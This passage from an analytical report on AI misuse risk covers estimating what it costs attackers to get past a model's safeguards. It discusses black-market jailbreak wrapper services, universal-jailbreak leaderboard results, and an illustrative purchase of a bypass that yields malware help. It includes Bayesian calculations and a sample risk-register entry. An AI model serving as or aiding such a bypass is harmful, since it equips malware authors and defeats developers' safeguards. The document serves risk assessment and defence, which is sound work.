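In the simulation, annual risk takes about three months to cross the developer's threshold after the universal jailbreak appears, because attackers still have work to do. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which is enough in this example. But the three months begin when the jailbreak becomes available. If an investigator finds it after it has been on sale for ten weeks, the developer has only about three weeks left.

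### Cost in SaferAI's models

The research organisation SaferAI models cybercrime in more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk in each of nine scenarios by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. AI can change any of the four factors, so the model can represent a service that attracts new attackers.

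However, the risk models omit circumvention cost because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by defeating safeguards or by using a modified open model. They say they could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets this access. They left that factor out because reports showed that even leading AI models could still be jailbroken, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

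An analyst who multiplies potential damage by the chance of defeating a model's safeguards also has to account for open models. Suppose AI would add $10 million of damage a year if every attacker had full access, and the chance of defeating a commercial model's safeguards is 30%. If no open model could help attackers, the expected added damage would be $3 million a year. But if an open model can already provide help that accounts for $8 million of the damage, the safeguards protect against only the remaining $2 million, and the expected total is $8.6 million ($8 million plus 30% of $2 million).

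The study uses some underground prices in a worked example about ransomware. The attackers are a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million, who target small and medium-sized companies. To see whether money would limit the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues collected prices for conventional criminal tools, some from 2013 and 2020. They concluded that tools cost only a few thousand dollars a month, so they entered "no limit" for cost. Staff time was the tighter constraint, limiting the group to about 150 attacks a year. After also considering historical figures, they settled on 200 a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

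Old prices matter little here because the only question was whether tools cost enough to hold the group back. Prices for AI services would lead to the same answer. Kriminal's $34.99 tier costs about $420 a year, while the study cites an estimate that some ransomware groups spend $100,000 a month. The answer could be different for the amateur in another scenario, who has up to $1,000 for an operation, since a $100 subscription would take a tenth of that budget.

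SaferAI doesn't recommend using its exact figures for decisions. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts estimated it for the others.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), sets out the general method. Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm. The paper lists four kinds of evidence that could inform the estimates: benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and incident reports. Market prices aren't on the list, and they would do poorly on one of the paper's criteria for a good benchmark, the ability to distinguish between AI systems. If free open models cap what sellers can charge, jailbroken access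 to a well-protected model may cost no more than access to a weak one.

The methodology paper also describes an approach by Rodriguez and others into which a price would fit more naturally. They identify the steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the cost of each. An analyst could subtract the circumvention cost from that saving. If AI saves 40 hours on a step, worth $2,000 at $50 an hour, and access costs $135 in money and time, the attacker is $1,865 better off. If access costs $2,500, the attacker is better off without the AI.

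### From an offer to a bound

Suppose an analyst wants to know what it costs a novice to get 200 useful answers about malware from a commercial model (Model M) in October 2026. The analyst should write down the attacker, the model, the kind and amount of help, and the date before searching for prices. Otherwise, they may choose a question to suit whatever is on sale.

Developers' risk thresholds can help with the wording of a risk estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes two that Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", and the other gives the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" seeking weapons far more destructive than those of the past. An entry labeled only "biological misuse" could refer to either, though the two groups would face very different costs.

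Next, the analyst classifies the offer. For example, the investigator might find a wrapper service that charges $60 a month for 600 messages and claims to run on Model M. If the service actually runs on an open model, the analyst would count it as evidence about open models rather than Model M.

With legal approval, the investigator orders from three sellers but receives only this service. It gives useful answers to 70 of 100 malware questions. Model M answers 20 of the same questions when asked directly, so the service seems to get past some refusals. At the service's 70% rate, 200 useful answers take about 286 messages, well within the monthly allowance.

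This makes it a verified offer, so its price can go into an upper bound. If ordering and checking the service takes two hours, the analyst should write that a buyer who knows which seller to use spends "at most $160", which includes $60 in money and $100 worth of time.

The bound is $160 for a buyer who knows which seller is honest. Fraud raises the expected cost for a buyer who doesn't. Only one of three orders was delivered, and dividing $160 by that delivery rate gives $480. Three orders are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and accounting for this uncertainty with the method used for the Malla purchases raises the expected cost to about $640.

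Selection can distort the result in both directions. Private deals and free jailbreaks never enter the sample, so the true cost may be much lower than any advertised price. But an investigator who tries many services and reports the best will tend to exaggerate how well it works. If ten services each have a 50% chance of answering any question, and the investigator asks each one ten questions, the top scorer will answer 7.4 on average. Testing only the top scorer on a second set of questions would remove this bias.

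### Adding test results

Direct tests of safeguards can show how loose a price bound is. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI in July. They tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak methods and 500 that experts put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

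| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

The $58 is far below the $1,725 that Kriminal's claimed sales could have paid for. The comparison is rough, since Kriminal probably uses Grok 4.3, on which the same team found fewer universal jailbreaks by random search. The $58 also covers only searching with the team's own toolkit, and presumably not building it. Even so, the bound from Kriminal's sales may have been at least ten times too high.

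The lower bounds for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to someone who searches the way Timm and colleagues did. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful but are often more complex and expensive. Someone who uses such an attack, or buys a jailbreak from its discoverer, might spend less than the bound.

An analyst who has both black-market prices and red-team results should use the cheapest route open to the attacker, not an average. Suppose Model M's developer reports that its red team needed six hours to find a bypass for malware, which comes to $600 at $100 an hour. If a novice can buy a bypass for $160, the analyst should use $160. If the red team had found nothing after weeks of work, $160 would still be the upper bound on the attacker's cost, but the analyst should check again that the service selling the bypass uses Model M.

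### Updating a probability

Often the evidence isn't good enough for a bound, and the analyst can only say how likely it is that defeat is cheap. For Model M, let "cheap" mean that a novice can get the 200 answers for less than $1,000, including the value of their time. Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move that probability:

P(cheap | evidence) = P × A / [P × A + (1 − P) × B]

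P is the starting probability, A is the chance of seeing the evidence if the safeguards are cheap to defeat, and B is the chance of seeing it if they are expensive to defeat. The values below are illustrative, with P set to 50%.

Unverified listings are common whether or not a working jailbreak exists, because a fraudster can advertise one that doesn't. If the chance of seeing a listing is 80% when a working jailbreak exists and 60% when none does, seeing one raises the probability that a working jailbreak exists from 50% to only 57%.

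A verified offer is much stronger evidence than an unverified one. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding and verifying an offer if defeat is cheap, and a 2% chance if it is costly. Finding one then raises the probability that defeat is cheap to 94%. If verification were perfect, the second figure would be zero, because a working offer for less than $1,000 would prove that defeat is cheap. The 2% allows for mistakes, such as verifying a service that secretly uses an open model.

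If the same search finds no verified offer, A is 0.7 and B is 0.98, and the probability falls from 50% to 42%. The average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting probability. Here the search has a 16% chance of finding an offer and an 84% chance of finding none, so the weighted average of 94% and 42% is 50%. If an analyst's figures make the probability rise whatever the search finds, they contain a mistake.

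Each result above applies only to the starting figure. An analyst who updates on an advertisement and then on a test of the same service would count part of the evidence twice. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | After an unverified listing | After a verified offer | After a search that verifies nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 94% | 42% |
| Start at 20% | 25% | 79% | 15% |
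| Start at 80% | 84% | 98% | 74% |
| Listings half as common if defeat is costly (B = 0.3) | 73% | 94% | 42% |
| Search finds a cheap bypass 60% of the time instead of 30% | 57% | 97% | 29% |
| False verification 10% of the time instead of 2% | 57% | 75% | 44% |

The starting figure has a large effect on the estimate, and it should come from tests of the model where they exist. Timm and colleagues' results would justify a higher starting figure for Grok 4.5 than for Fable 5, at least in the subjects where Grok failed. After a verified offer, the rate of false verification matters more than the thoroughness of the search, because doubling the chance of finding a bypass adds only three points. Thoroughness matters most when the search finds nothing. An investigator with limited time should therefore confirm which model is behind a promising offer before looking for more advertisements.

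These probabilities can be used in the example with 40 attempts a year. The AI adds 0.16 successful attacks a year if defeating its safeguards is costly, and 1.08 if it is cheap. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected addition is 0.62. Finding an unverified listing raises this to 0.69, and finding a verified offer raises it to 1.02. A search that finds no offers lowers it to 0.54.

### What a reviewer should check

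A reviewer can easily spot an asking price used as a point estimate, because the entry gives a number without "at most" or a range. The reviewer should ask whether anyone received the service, and what it would cost a buyer who had to find an honest seller. The service for Model M is priced at $60, but an informed buyer spends $160 and an uninformed one can expect to spend $640.

It is harder to notice when an analyst has mistaken a lack of offers for evidence of strong safeguards. In the example, finding no offers lowers the probability that a cheap bypass exists by only eight percentage points. To bring it below 10%, the search would have to find and verify a cheap bypass about 89% of the time when one exists. Few investigators could claim that detection rate, particularly if they searched only English-language forums.

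Repeated advertisements can distort an estimate even more. One seller in the Malla study posted 11 of the 25 listings. If an analyst treated 11 unverified listings as independent, each with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability would rise from 50% to 96%, higher than after a verified offer. If the analyst counted them as one service, it would rise to only 57%.

A price for one model may not apply to its competitors, or even to its next version. Finding a universal jailbreak at random cost nearly five times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Grok 4.5. Expert attempts produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 comes from subjects where its safeguards failed, so it isn't a sound estimate for biology, where expert attempts found no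 universal jailbreak.

Before attributing a rise or fall in price to safeguards, analysts need to compare it with changes in the seller's other costs. Suppose a subscription to a wrapper service falls from $30 to $20 while the cost of the model usage behind it falls from $12 to $3. Cheaper usage explains $9 of the $10 drop, and competition could easily explain the remaining dollar.

A team can also test its reviewers. SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to check 12 probability estimates, after secretly falsifying three of the estimates and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test was small, with one reviewer and three planted errors, but a risk team could easily run a similar one by putting a duplicate listing or a price for the wrong model into a draft.

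### A sample entry for a risk register

The entry below uses the invented offer for Model M. The entry expires after 30 days because providers can close a bypass at any time. The probability should then return to the starting figure of 50%. Lowering it to 42% would require a new search that found nothing.

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Risk | Novices use Model M to write malware |
| Attacker | One person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
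| Help | 200 useful answers about malware within a month |
| Offer | Wrapper service, $60 a month for 600 messages, bought on 20 October 2026; two orders from other sellers never arrived |
| Verification | Useful answers to 70 of 100 questions, compared with 20 from Model M directly; answers to harmless questions matched Model M's |
| Bound | At most $160 for a buyer who knows the seller; expected cost about $640 for one who doesn't; no lower bound. Time valued at $50 an hour; risk of exposure not included |
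| Testing evidence | Developer's red team found a bypass for malware in six expert hours |
| Probability that the cost is below $1,000 | 94%, starting from 50%; 79% if the starting figure is 20% |
| Effect on the estimate | Expected successful attacks added by the AI rise from 0.62 to 1.02 a year, assuming 40 attempts |
| Scope | This version of Model M and malware only; not biology, other models or groups with their own experts |
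| Main doubt | The service may send some questions to a different model |
| Expiry | 19 November 2026, or earlier if the provider updates Model M or its filters, or the service closes |
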